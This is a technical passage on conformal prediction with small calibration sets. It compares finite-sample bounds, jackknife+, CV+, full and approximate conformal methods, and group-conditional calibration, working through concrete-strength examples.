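For 95% confidence, the simple formula gives a margin of √(ln 20/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the user would calibrate at 93.9% for 90% coverage, while the exact calculation requires an average coverage of only 91.5%. With 100 cases the margin is 12 points, and the user would have to calibrate at 102%, which is impossible. The simple formula is a poor choice for small sets because it requires at least 150 cases to give this guarantee, compared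 with 29 for the exact calculation.

Colombo extends the bound to coverage at individual inputs. Averaged over calibration sets, 90% marginal coverage implies that at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. If more than 20% had coverage below 50%, those inputs alone would push the overall miss rate above 10%. For a single calibration set, the bound also subtracts the margin and the probability of an unlucky draw. With 100 cases and a margin of 10 points, it guarantees only a 46% probability that coverage at a randomly chosen input is at least 50%. This guarantees almost nothing about any particular kind of concrete, although actual coverage may be much better.

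### Prior knowledge about the errors

With few calibration cases, knowledge from outside the set can help keep the intervals narrow. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) uses the expectation that a good model's errors average about zero. Its method, RoBAS, combines two simple scores. One is the absolute error, which works well if the model is unbiased. The other is the error's distance from the average calibration error, which also works for a biased model, but that average is noisy with only ten cases.

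If r is the error of one case, and r̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the n other errors, the simpler version of RoBAS uses the score

$$S = |r - a\,\bar r|, \qquad a = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2/n}, \qquad v^2 = \max\!\left(\bar r^{\,2} - \frac{s^2}{n},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose ten errors in predicted concrete strength have a standard deviation of 4 megapascals, so that s²/n is 1.6. If the errors average 1 megapascal, this could easily be chance, and a is zero. If they average 6 megapascals, v² is 34.4 and a is 0.96, so the interval moves by 0.96 × 6, or about 5.7 megapascals, to correct the bias. A second version, RoBAS-Full, gets a similar adjustment from a full Bayesian model of the errors.

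Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method with 5, 10, 25 and 50 calibration cases. In one experiment, they trained a random forest to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50. They then calibrated and tested it either on the same age range or on people over 50. The table gives widths averaged over 300 trials with ten calibration cases, relative to the absolute-error score's width on the same age range.

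| Score | Ages 18 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Distance from the average error | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| Bayesian score with a less flexible prior | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| RoBAS-Full | 1.01 | 0.85 |

For people over 50, almost all of RoBAS's improvement comes from correcting the model's bias, and the average-error score corrects it nearly as well. The main advantage of RoBAS is that the user doesn't need to know in advance whether the model is biased. With 50 calibration cases from the original age range, all five methods produced intervals whose widths were within 1% of each other.

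The method assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, though the training data may come from another population. If the errors do not average zero as expected, the intervals may be wider than necessary but still have the right marginal coverage. With five calibration cases, however, the highest nominal level a finite interval can have is 83.3%, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues used instead of 90%.

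RoBAS does not make coverage more predictable from one calibration set to the next. It also computes each score using the other calibration errors, which is a form of full conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that full conformal prediction has no general guarantee for a single dataset, so the ranks calculated from the Beta distribution do not apply to RoBAS.

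### Known averages and unlabelled cases

Information from outside the calibration set can reduce the variation in coverage itself. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration cases so that their averages match values known from elsewhere. Suppose production records show that 5% of a plant's mixes are high-strength, but three of the 20 calibration mixes are. Each of those three then gets a weight of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, and each of the other 17 gets 0.95/17 ≈ 0.056, instead of an equal weight of 0.05. The threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the same scores.

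If the known value is a group's share π of the population, the variance of true coverage in large samples is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\alpha(1-\alpha) - \pi(1-\pi)\,(C_1 - C_0)^2\Big]$$

where C₁ is coverage inside the group and C₀ is coverage outside it. The second term is the improvement over ordinary conformal calibration. If the intervals cover 52% of high-strength mixes and 92% of ordinary ones, as in the first example of group coverage, knowing the 5% share reduces the variance by about 8%. This is worth about as much as two more calibration cases in a set of 20. Information that better predicts which outcomes the intervals will miss would help more.

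When the population average is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it from cases with known inputs but no measured outcome. A concrete plant, for example, may have thousands of recipes on file but only 20 crushed samples. With 20 labelled cases and 180 unlabelled ones, the method achieves 90% of the variance reduction that knowing the average exactly would give.

Reweighting breaks the ranking argument, so the exact guarantee of average coverage becomes approximate. The proven error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and its constants are so large that with fewer than about 300 calibration cases it does not rule out zero coverage, although actual coverage is likely to be far better than that.

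*Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) presents a method meant to make the average interval width depend less on the calibration set. It needs many labelled cases from a similar task and many unlabelled cases from the task of interest. The inputs of the two tasks may differ considerably, but similar inputs must lead to similar outcomes. For example, a concrete plant might use years of tests from another plant with a different mix of products.

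The method first uses the other task to learn how the scores depend on the inputs. It averages the resulting predictions over the unlabelled inputs to estimate the score distribution, then adjusts this estimate towards the scores in the small calibration set. A tuning parameter controls the adjustment. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary conformal threshold, while very large values make the threshold depend entirely on the other task. Intermediate values give more stable widths, but coverage then depends on how similar the tasks are.

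*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) keeps the exact marginal guarantee by using outside information only before the final calibration. The method uses synthetic labels to learn how the scores vary between inputs, and a few trusted labels to correct errors in the synthetic ones. A separate set of trusted cases then sets the final threshold. On eight regression benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals and more even coverage across inputs. But dividing the trusted labels leaves fewer for setting the threshold. If a user has 40 and keeps 20 for the threshold, true coverage still follows the Beta(19, 2) distribution, with a 7% chance of being below 80%.

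## Calibrating without setting data aside

Split conformal calibration uses each labelled case once, either to train the network or to calibrate it. With 100 cases, moving more of them to the calibration set makes coverage more predictable but leaves fewer for training. The earlier linear example, with 20 inputs and normal noise, shows the size of both effects. The last column compares the width of correct 90% intervals with the width that a model trained on all 100 cases would need.

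| Training cases | Calibration cases | Standard deviation of true coverage | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 8.3 points | 1% |
| 80 | 20 | 6.3 points | 3% |
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 points | 16% |
| 30 | 70 | 3.5 points | 60% |

Several methods avoid this choice by using every case for both purposes. They need more computation or offer weaker guarantees, and often both.

### Leave-one-out errors

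The jackknife leaves each of the 100 cases out in turn. For case i, it trains a model μ₋ᵢ on the other 99 cases and records the error Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|. The interval for a new case is the prediction of a model trained on all 100 cases, plus or minus the 91st smallest of the 100 errors. Ranking the full model's training errors instead would not work, because that model was fitted to the 100 known outcomes but not to the new one, so its training errors are not exchangeable with its error on the new case. In the linear example with 50 cases, squared leave-one-out errors average 1.71σ², very close to the 1.69σ² for new cases.

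However, the leave-one-out errors come from models trained on 99 cases, while the centre of the interval comes from a model trained on 100, which matters when removing one case changes the predictions a lot. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) simulated least-squares regression with 100 cases and between 5 and 200 inputs. The jackknife's 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage for most numbers of inputs, but only about 50% with 100 inputs, where least squares is least stable. Barber and colleagues also constructed an artificial case with zero coverage, using an algorithm that always predicts worse with n cases than with n − 1.

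### How jackknife+ builds an interval

Jackknife+ drops the model trained on all the cases. Each leave-one-out model predicts the new outcome, and its own error Rᵢ is added to and subtracted from that prediction. With k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the interval is

$$\Big[\,(n+1-k)\text{-th smallest of } \mu_{-i}(x) - R_i,\;\; k\text{-th smallest of } \mu_{-i}(x) + R_i\,\Big]$$

Nine concrete mixes are just enough for a 90% interval. With n = 9, k is 9, so the interval runs from the smallest lower value to the largest upper value. All figures in the table are in megapascals.

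| Mix left out | Error on that mix | Prediction for the new mix | Prediction minus error | Prediction plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 43 |
| 2 | 5 | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 39 | 37 | 41 |
| 4 | 7 | 40 | 33 | 47 |
| 5 | 6 | 44 | 38 | **50** |
| 6 | 1 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| 7 | 4 | 38 | 34 | 42 |
| 8 | 6 | 36 | **30** | 42 |
| 9 | 8 | 41 | 33 | 49 |

If the model trained on all nine mixes predicts 40 megapascals, the ordinary jackknife gives 40 ± 8, or 32 to 48. Jackknife+ gives 30 to 50. The extra width comes from mixes 5 and 8, whose removal shifts the prediction for the new mix by 4 megapascals. If no removal changed the prediction, the two intervals would be identical.

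The method also works with other nonconformity scores. For a mean-variance network, Sᵢ is the leave-one-out error divided by the predicted standard deviation, and the values to rank are μ₋ᵢ(x) ± Sᵢσ₋ᵢ(x).

### Why the guarantee is 80% and not 90%

Barber and colleagues prove that jackknife+ intervals with a nominal level of 1 − α have at least 1 − 2α coverage on average, for any exchangeable data and any training method that treats the cases symmetrically. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020), which adapts the method to ensembles, attributes this to a restored symmetry, because the model that predicts both the new case and the case it is compared with was trained on neither.

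The proof adds the new case to the 100 labelled ones and compares the cases in pairs, using for each pair a hypothetical model trained on the other 99.

1. Call a case extreme if its error is the larger one in at least 91 of its 100 comparisons.
2. If the new outcome falls outside the jackknife+ interval, it lies beyond at least 91 of the upper values or at least 91 of the lower ones. The new case is then extreme.
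3. An extreme case has the larger error in all but nine comparisons at most. Among s extreme cases there are s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair at least one case does not have the larger error. So s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, which gives s ≤ 19.
4. By exchangeability, the new case is as likely to be extreme as any other. The probability is at most 19/101, or 18.8%.

A better proof could not remove the factor of two, because Barber and colleagues construct data and an algorithm for which coverage approaches 1 − 2α as the number of cases grows. Their bound on that example is uninformative at n = 100, however. A more cautious version, jackknife-minmax, restores the full 1 − α guarantee. It adds the k-th smallest error to the highest prediction and subtracts it from the lowest, which gives 28 to 52 for the nine mixes. In Barber and colleagues' experiments, its coverage was usually above 90%.

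Coverage is close to 1 − α if removing one case rarely changes a prediction by much, but the proven bound is too loose for small datasets. With 100 cases and a method that averages the five nearest neighbours, it guarantees only 0.6% coverage, so the general guarantee of 80% is far more useful.

In practice, the coverage of jackknife+ is usually near the nominal level. Barber and colleagues tested it with ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on three datasets, which covered crime rates, blog comments and medical care. They drew 200 training cases at random from each dataset, 20 times. Jackknife+ averaged very close to 90% coverage throughout, and its intervals were often narrower than those from split conformal calibration, sometimes by a wide margin. In the simulation with 100 cases, it also kept 90% coverage with 100 inputs, where the ordinary jackknife failed.

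### Ten networks instead of a hundred

Training 100 small networks may take minutes, but for larger ones the training time matters. CV+, the cross-validation version, divides the cases into K groups and trains K models, each with a different group left out. For each case, the model trained without it is used to calculate the case's error and a prediction for the new input. Regier's cross-fitting, described earlier, uses the same technique to fit variances.

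With ten groups, each model trains on 90 cases instead of 99, so errors and intervals are usually slightly larger. The worst-case guarantee that Barber and colleagues give is also weaker:

$$1-2\alpha-\min(a,b), \qquad a=\frac{2(K-1)}{n+K}, \qquad b=\frac{n-K}{n(K+1)}$$

For 100 cases split into ten groups and a nominal level of 90%, CV+ guarantees coverage of at least 71.8%. Actual coverage in the experiments was typically 90% or slightly more.

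These guarantees are averages over datasets, and no counterpart of the Beta distribution describes how far coverage can deviate for a single dataset. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) recounts a 2023 result by Bian and Barber that, without further assumptions, CV+ can guarantee coverage for the dataset at hand if each group is large enough, but jackknife+ and full conformal prediction cannot. Groups of ten cases are probably too small for that guarantee to be useful.

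### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction restores the 1 − α guarantee by including the new case in the training data. The new case's outcome is unknown, so the method tests every possible value. To test 55 megapascals for a new mix, an engineer would add the mix to the 100 labelled ones, record its strength as 55, retrain the network, and keep 55 in the interval if the new mix's error is at most the 91st smallest of the other 100 errors. When the tested value is the true one, all 101 cases have influenced the network in the same way, so their errors are exchangeable and the usual ranking argument applies.

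Full conformal prediction requires training one network for each candidate value and each new case. For 100 new mixes and 200 candidate strengths, that means training 20,000 networks. A grid also leaves gaps between the candidates, and Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) note in *Approximating full conformal prediction* that such approximations often have no coverage guarantee.

Full conformal prediction can also give an infinite interval if the network is too flexible. If the network can fit all 101 cases exactly, whatever strength the engineer tries, every error is zero and every candidate strength stays in the interval. Barber and colleagues saw this with least squares whenever there were more inputs than cases. The method therefore needs a network regularised enough to leave informative errors.

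For some simpler models, the amount of computation is manageable. In ridge regression, each error is a linear function of the candidate value, so one fit gives the exact interval. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, apply the method to polynomial approximations of computationally demanding engineering simulations. They find the two ends of the interval with a root-finding algorithm instead of testing a whole grid of candidate values. They also advise against splitting the data in such work, because there are usually too few simulation runs to set any aside.

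### Approximating the refit

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, train a network once and estimate how its weights would change if the new case were added. Let f(x) be the trained network's prediction, φ the gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights θ, and H the sum of φφᵀ over the training cases plus a constant for the weight penalty. For a candidate value y, the estimated new weights are

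$$\hat\theta(y) = \theta + \frac{y - f(x)}{1+h}\,H^{-1}\varphi, \qquad h = \varphi^\top H^{-1}\varphi$$

h measures how strongly the new case would pull its own prediction. If h is 0.25 and the candidate is 10 megapascals above the prediction, retraining would raise the prediction by about 2 and leave an error of 10/1.25 = 8. The method also treats the network as linear in its weights near θ, so each training case's error changes linearly with y. The rank of the new case's error can change only where its absolute value equals that of a training case's error. The method computes these points directly, without a grid or any retraining.

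The best-performing form of the method also adjusts each error for how much the case influences its own prediction. Tailor and colleagues compared this form with constant-width split conformal calibration on five small benchmark datasets from the public UCI repository, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives results at nominal 90% coverage. The last two columns show how much narrower the Gauss-Newton intervals were than split conformal intervals that used a half or a quarter of the available cases for calibration.

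| Dataset (cases) | Gauss-Newton coverage | Split coverage (half) | Narrower than split (half) | Narrower than split (quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 87.4% | 89.6% | 38% | 31% |
| Boston house prices (506) | 90.6% | 89.6% | 14% | 9% |
| Energy (768) | 88.3% | 89.4% | 25% | 20% |
| Concrete (1,030) | 89.6% | 89.9% | 18% | 10% |
| Wine (1,599) | 91.2% | 90.4% | 4% | under 1% |

The gains are real, but their size depends partly on how much data the split method sets aside. Setting aside half of a small dataset handicaps that method, and setting aside a quarter instead reduces the gains on every dataset. The two largest gains, on yacht and energy, also come with coverage below 90%. Tailor and colleagues count both results as valid because they fall within the range expected by chance for a single dataset of that size. But the results are averages over ten repeats of ten-fold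 cross-validation, and both are more than four reported standard errors below 90%, so slight undercoverage seems more likely than chance.

The method has no coverage guarantee, and its coverage was clearly too low on some larger datasets. On 45,730 proteins, nominal 90% intervals covered 87.5% and nominal 95% intervals covered 93.0%. The shortfall was smaller on bicycle rentals, where nominal 95% intervals covered 94.4%. Coverage can also be too high. When a large image network predicted the position of animals' faces, nominal 90% regions covered 94.1%, compared with 91.8% for split conformal regions.

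Network size is another limit, because H has a row and a column for every weight and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Large networks therefore need an approximation, and the one that takes the least computation lets only the last layer change in response to the new case. On the bicycle, crime and protein data, the resulting intervals contained the true value far too rarely, presumably because a new case would also change the earlier layers.

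Tailor and colleagues' fix is to train the network on one part of the data and apply the procedure to a separate calibration set, using an exact solution of the linearised network. Coverage on the protein data rose to 89.8%. But this fix requires setting data aside again, and on the Boston data its intervals were 23% wider than those of ordinary split conformal calibration.

They also ran full conformal prediction without the approximation on simulated data, with 500 training cases, 100 new cases and a coarse grid of 50 values. It took about 5,000 times as long as the approximation. Its 90% intervals were 22% narrower, but they covered 87.0% of outcomes, compared with 91.0% for the approximation, so the 22% figure overstates its advantage.

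Bhattacharyya and colleagues give such approximations a coverage guarantee with a "tournament correction". For each labelled case i, they train a network without that case, add both case i and the new case by the same approximate update, and then compare the two cases' errors. Coverage is then at least 1 − 2α, however poor the approximation. But this requires training one network per labelled case, as many as jackknife+, which has the same guarantee and needs no approximation.

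Other methods use shortcuts whose error can be bounded. In *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, Cong and Liu (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out models for jackknife+ from a single fit and prove that the 1 − 2α guarantee still holds in large samples. Their proof requires a convex loss and a model built on a linear combination of the inputs, which excludes deep networks. In *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, Lee and Zhang (2025) speed up full conformal prediction by using bounds on how much one case can change the model. They derive these bounds for several methods, including neural networks.

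### Correcting quantile regression from a single fit

The undercoverage of linear quantile regression grows with d/n, the number of inputs per training case. Gibbs and colleagues correct it without setting data aside, and without assuming the particular linear model behind the correction formula discussed earlier. They propose three methods, two of which depend on leave-one-out coverage:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{y_i \le \hat q_{-i}(x_i)\}$$

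Here q̂₋ᵢ is the quantile fitted without case i. Computing this directly would take n fits for every setting tried, but Gibbs and colleagues found a way to compute it from one fit.

Fitting a quantile also gives each training case a weight ηᵢ, the slope of its pinball loss. The weight is τ if the outcome lies above the fitted quantile and −(1 − τ) if it lies below. An unpenalised fit with d inputs and an intercept passes exactly through about d + 1 outcomes, whose weights lie between these two values. A positive weight means that without the case, the fit would drop below its outcome. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of cases with ηᵢ ≤ 0. Gibbs and colleagues prove this for continuous outcomes with either a small quadratic penalty on every coefficient or a little random noise in the inputs. On real data, the rule was accurate without the penalty or the noise.

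**Level adjustment** trains at whatever level brings leave-one-out coverage closest to the target. In simulations with a target of τ = 0.9, it worked up to about d/n = 0.1. Beyond that, even training at a level close to 1 gave too little coverage.

This is because, as the level approaches 1, the fitted quantile rises until no training outcome is above it and it passes through about d + 1 of them. Most of these have positive weights, so each would fall above the quantile if it were left out of the fit. Leave-one-out coverage therefore cannot go much above 1 − (d + 1)/n. With 200 cases and 40 inputs, the ceiling is about 80%, too low for a target of 90%. The simple formula given earlier puts the limit for τ = 0.9 at d/n = 0.2, but it is inaccurate at levels this close to 1. By the same argument, d/n can be at most about 0.05 for each end of a 90% interval, which means at least about 20 cases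 per input.

Gibbs and colleagues overcome the ceiling by adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. A strongly penalised fit is nearly flat and can lie above almost all outcomes while touching only a few. They search over penalties and levels together, keep the pairs that give the target leave-one-out coverage, and choose the one whose misses are least related to any single input. Adjusting the penalty alone could also restore coverage but tended to shrink the coefficients too much.

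**Additive adjustment.** Conformalized quantile regression adds a constant after the model is fitted. Additive adjustment instead sets the intercept to a constant, chosen using leave-one-out coverage, and fits the other coefficients with that constant in place. Those coefficients can offset part of the constant, and when the ratio of predictors to observations (d/n) was 0.3 or more, coverage was too low even with the largest constant allowed. Adding a ridge penalty corrected the low coverage.

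The third method, fixed dual thresholding, is a deterministic version of full conformal prediction. In the earlier, randomized version, Gibbs and colleagues added the new case to the quantile regression with a candidate outcome and kept every candidate whose weight η fell below a random cutoff. This gives exactly the right coverage on average, but with 200 cases and 40 inputs, the upper limit could vary by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw. Fixed dual thresholding replaces the random cutoff with the τ-quantile of the weights from the training fit. It still needs considerable computation for each new case, whereas the level and additive adjustments predict as quickly as ordinary quantile regression.

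All three methods reached the target of 90% coverage on two real datasets. One covered crime rates, with 400 training cases and up to 99 inputs, and the other covered the sharing of news articles, with 200 training cases and up to 55 inputs. Ordinary quantile regression fell further below 90% as inputs were added. The level and additive adjustments gave the shortest intervals of the methods with correct coverage, which included conformalized quantile regression with a quarter of the data set aside. The randomised method's median interval was up to twice as long as the level adjustment's. Fixed thresholding gave longer intervals than the two adjustments, but its misses were less related to the inputs.

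The coverage theory applies to linear quantile regression with normally distributed inputs, in the limit where d and n grow together with d/n below about 0.64. It gives no exact guarantee for 100 cases and does not transfer directly to deep networks. The rule for the weights requires a loss that is convex in the coefficients, so that a positive weight reliably shows where the refitted quantile would go. Retraining a deep network without one case can change all of its layers in ways that no such weight reflects.

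One could apply the methods to the last layer of a quantile network, which is linear in its features. The leave-one-out argument would hold for that layer if the earlier layers were trained on other data, as in a pretrained network. If they were trained on the same 100 cases, the features would already be fitted to every outcome, and the calculated coverage would probably be too high.

### Choosing a method for 100 cases

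The table compares the methods for 100 labelled cases and a nominal level of 90%. The guarantees are for average coverage.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage | Suitability for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | Any network, but with fewer training cases |
| Jackknife+ | 100 | 80% | Small networks |
| Jackknife-minmax | 100 | 90% | Small networks, with wide intervals |
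| CV+ with ten groups | 10 | 71.8% | Most networks |
| Full conformal | One per candidate value and new case | 90% | Too costly, and uninformative if the network fits every case |
| Gauss-Newton approximation | 1 | None | Small, well-regularised networks |
| Level or additive adjustment | One per setting tried | None at this size | Linear models, or a last layer on fixed features |

CV+ is a reasonable default for a small network, since training it ten times is usually practical and measured coverage has been close to nominal. An engineer who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 90% can use split conformal calibration or run jackknife+ at a nominal 95%. With normal errors and stable predictions, the higher level makes the intervals about 19% wider. That is more than the 3% lost by setting aside 20 of the 100 cases in the linear example, so jackknife+ would be worth using only if the network's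 accuracy fell sharply with fewer training cases.

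## Coverage for rare groups and rare outcomes

Split conformal calibration normally corrects every interval with the same number, which the common cases largely determine. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, that number is the 91st smallest score, so nine scores lie above it. If only five of the 100 cases belong to a rare group, all five could be among those nine, and doubling their errors would then leave the correction unchanged.

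The correction can even lower a rare group's coverage. Suppose the noise in concrete strength has a standard deviation of 5 megapascals for ordinary mixes and 10 for the 5% of mixes that are high-strength, and a Gaussian network predicts 7.5 for both. The table's values hold for correct predicted means, normal errors and unlimited calibration data.

| 90% intervals | Distance either side (megapascals) | Ordinary mixes covered | High-strength mixes covered | All mixes covered |
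|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.3 | 99% | 78% | 98% |
| One correction for all | 8.6 | 92% | 61% | 90% |
| One correction per group | 8.2 and 16.4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The uncorrected intervals are too wide on average, so a single correction shortens all of them, including the high-strength ones that were already too short. Separate corrections avoid this, here with almost no increase in average width, which is 8.6 megapascals either side in both of the last two rows.

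### A separate correction for each group

Mondrian calibration computes one threshold per group. (The name comes from the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases are grids of rectangles.) If group g has n_g calibration cases, its threshold is the k_g-th smallest score among those cases, and the guarantee holds inside every group:

$$k_g = \lceil (n_g+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil, \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{group } g\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

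The proof uses the same ranking argument. If all the cases are exchangeable, the cases within one group are too, so the score of a new high-strength mix is equally likely to have any rank among the high-strength scores, regardless of the scores of the ordinary mixes.

Vovk motivates the method with a predictor whose error rate is 5% overall but 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% label. The method also allows each group to have a different nominal coverage level. An engineer could ask for 95% coverage of high-strength mixes, where a mistake might be more serious, and accept 80% for the rest. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* adds that each group can have its own nonconformity score.

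The groups can be defined using the training set, so an engineer can group mixes by the network's predicted strength or predicted standard deviation, which are both known before anyone crushes a sample. Choosing the group boundaries after looking at the calibration errors would break the coverage guarantee, because the groups would then depend on the same scores that set their thresholds.

### Grouping by the true outcome

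A recipe's group is known in advance, but a patient's diagnosis is what the model has to predict. Class-conditional calibration gets around this by testing every possible label against the threshold for its own class. With a score s(x, y) and a threshold q̂_y computed only from calibration cases whose true label was y, the prediction set is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q_y\,\}$$

If the patient has the rare disease, coverage depends on the test that compares the patient with earlier patients who had it, so the guarantee holds for that disease. This kind of coverage suits problems where the input almost determines the label. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, give the example of a photograph of a dog, whose correct label involves no chance.

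The class guarantee is harder to apply to continuous targets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves it only for labels with a positive probability, and an exact strength such as 72.4 megapascals has zero probability. The engineer would have to divide the strengths into ranges and calibrate each range separately. Suppose the threshold for the absolute error is 8 megapascals for strengths below 60 and 20 for strengths of 60 or above. If the predicted strength of a mix is 45, candidate strengths from 37 to 53 pass the first threshold and those from 60 to 65 pass the second. Joining the two ranges into one interval, 37 to 65, keeps the guarantee but adds the strengths between 53 and 60, which did not pass.

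Every mix with a predicted strength above 40 gets some of the upper range in this way, including recipes that almost never produce such strong samples. Coverage given the outcome requires this extra width, and it is a different requirement from coverage given the input. Grouping by predicted strength avoids both the gap and the extra width, but it guarantees coverage only for mixes predicted to be strong, not for samples that turn out to be strong.

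### Fifteen imbalanced datasets

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured how badly a single threshold can fail. Their 3,150 runs covered 15 two-class datasets, seven types of model, three ways of adjusting the models' probabilities and ten random seeds. The rarer class made up between 0.17% and 30% of the cases, depending on the dataset. The basic score was one minus the predicted probability of the true label, and the nominal coverage was 90%.

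| Calibration | Coverage of the rarer class | Labels per prediction set | Sets without exactly one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| One threshold, adaptive score | 55.6% | 1.09 | 19.8% |
| One threshold per class | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |

The adaptive score adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. It helped, but left almost half of the rare cases uncovered.

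The most extreme result came from sensor data on heavy trucks, where failures of the air pressure system make up 1.7% of the records. A method that is allowed to miss 10% of all cases can therefore miss every failure and still meet its target. With gradient-boosted decision trees, a single threshold covered 0.8% of failures, while a separate threshold for each class covered 89.8%. The shortfall was smaller for credit defaults, which make up 22% of their dataset. Separate thresholds raised their coverage from 57.7% to 90.3%.

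Separate thresholds produced larger prediction sets than a single threshold. Based on the last two columns of the table, about 37% of the sets from separate thresholds contained both labels, compared with about 8% for a single threshold. In a two-class problem, such a set gives no information about the case, and Singh and colleagues would pass the case to a human reviewer. Their benchmark also includes an ordinary classifier tuned to weight a missed rare case ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It identified 80% of the rare cases while always giving a single label. Much of the improvement over a single conformal threshold is therefore possible without larger sets, although this classifier has no coverage guarantee.

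Adjusting the probabilities with isotonic regression made the sets larger on average in the results reported by Singh and colleagues, although they write that it made them smaller. For random forests, the average set grew from 1.22 to 1.40 labels, and coverage of the rarer class rose from 90.6% to 94.0%. Tied scores are a likely reason, since isotonic regression gives many cases the same probability and ties raise conformal coverage.

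None of the seven models was a neural network, but the same failure could occur with one, because it comes from ranking the scores to set the threshold, and any model can produce larger scores for rare cases. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) reports the same failure in drug discovery. Overall coverage met its 90% target, but minority-class coverage was 64.8% in data on whether molecules enter the brain, 38.9% for one measure of toxicity, and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials. Using a separate threshold for each class restored minority coverage to the target on all four datasets, but made the prediction sets modestly larger.

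### Interpolated corrections in particle physics

Dubey and colleagues also calibrated the Gaussian and quantile networks for scattering amplitudes discussed earlier, each on 5,000 fresh simulated collisions. Overall coverage then matched the nominal level almost exactly at every level they tested.

Calibration did not reliably improve local coverage. Without added noise, it shortened all of the Gaussian network's intervals. Coverage improved at low energies, where the intervals had been too wide, but got worse in the high-energy tail, as it did for the high-strength mixes in the concrete example. The quantile network needed little correction overall, so calibration left its poor coverage in the tail almost unchanged.

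Mondrian calibration would need enough cases in every energy range, and the tail has few. Dubey and colleagues instead propose FALCON (field-adapted local conformal prediction), which lets the correction vary smoothly between ranges:

1. Choose ten evenly spaced energy ranges and simulate 100 new collisions in each.
2. Compute the conformal threshold separately in each range.
3. Draw straight lines between the ten thresholds, which gives a local correction c(x) for every collision.
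4. Include c(x) in the nonconformity score and calibrate once more on the 5,000 cases.

The last step is there because interpolated thresholds have no guarantee of their own. For the quantile network, with lower output L(x) and upper output U(x), the method subtracts the local correction from the score of Romano and colleagues:

$$S = \max\{L(x)-y,\; y-U(x)\} - c(x), \qquad C(x) = [\,L(x)-c(x)-\hat q,\;\; U(x)+c(x)+\hat q\,]$$

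For the Gaussian network, it divides the scaled error by c(x) instead, and the interval becomes μ(x) ± q̂ c(x) σ(x). In both cases c(x) depends only on the 1,000 extra collisions, so the new scores remain exchangeable and the usual marginal guarantee holds.

Suppose a quantile network predicts concrete strength, and its local threshold is 1 megapascal (MPa) at a predicted strength of 40 MPa and 5 MPa at 80 MPa. A mix with a predicted strength of 60 MPa, halfway between, gets a correction of 3 MPa. If the network's interval for that mix is 50 to 68 MPa and the final calibration gives q̂ = 0.4 MPa, each end moves outward by 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 MPa, so the corrected interval runs from 46.6 to 71.4 MPa.

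With these corrections, coverage stayed close to 68% across the energy range until there were too few test cases to measure it. For collisions with two gluons, coverage was mostly less than ten percentage points above the target. Ten new collisions per range were too few for stable local coverage, and using more than 100 gave no further improvement.

The result is encouraging for anyone who can simulate rare cases on demand, but a concrete laboratory would have to make and crush 1,000 extra samples, spread evenly over the strengths instead of in their natural proportions. Dubey and colleagues measured local coverage on separate collisions, but in the same ten energy ranges where they had fitted the corrections. Coverage looks less even when mapped by energy and scattering angle, with overly wide intervals in many patches where collisions are sparse. They also did not run Mondrian calibration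 on the same extra data, so the experiment does not show how much the interpolation itself contributes.

### A group with eight calibration cases

Suppose eight of the calibration mixes are high-strength. At a 90% nominal level, their threshold should be the score with rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so the interval for every high-strength mix is infinite. Similarly, class-conditional calibration includes a class this small in every prediction set, however unlikely the class is for the input. If outcomes were divided into ranges and treated as classes, every prediction would include all strengths in any range with eight or fewer calibration cases.

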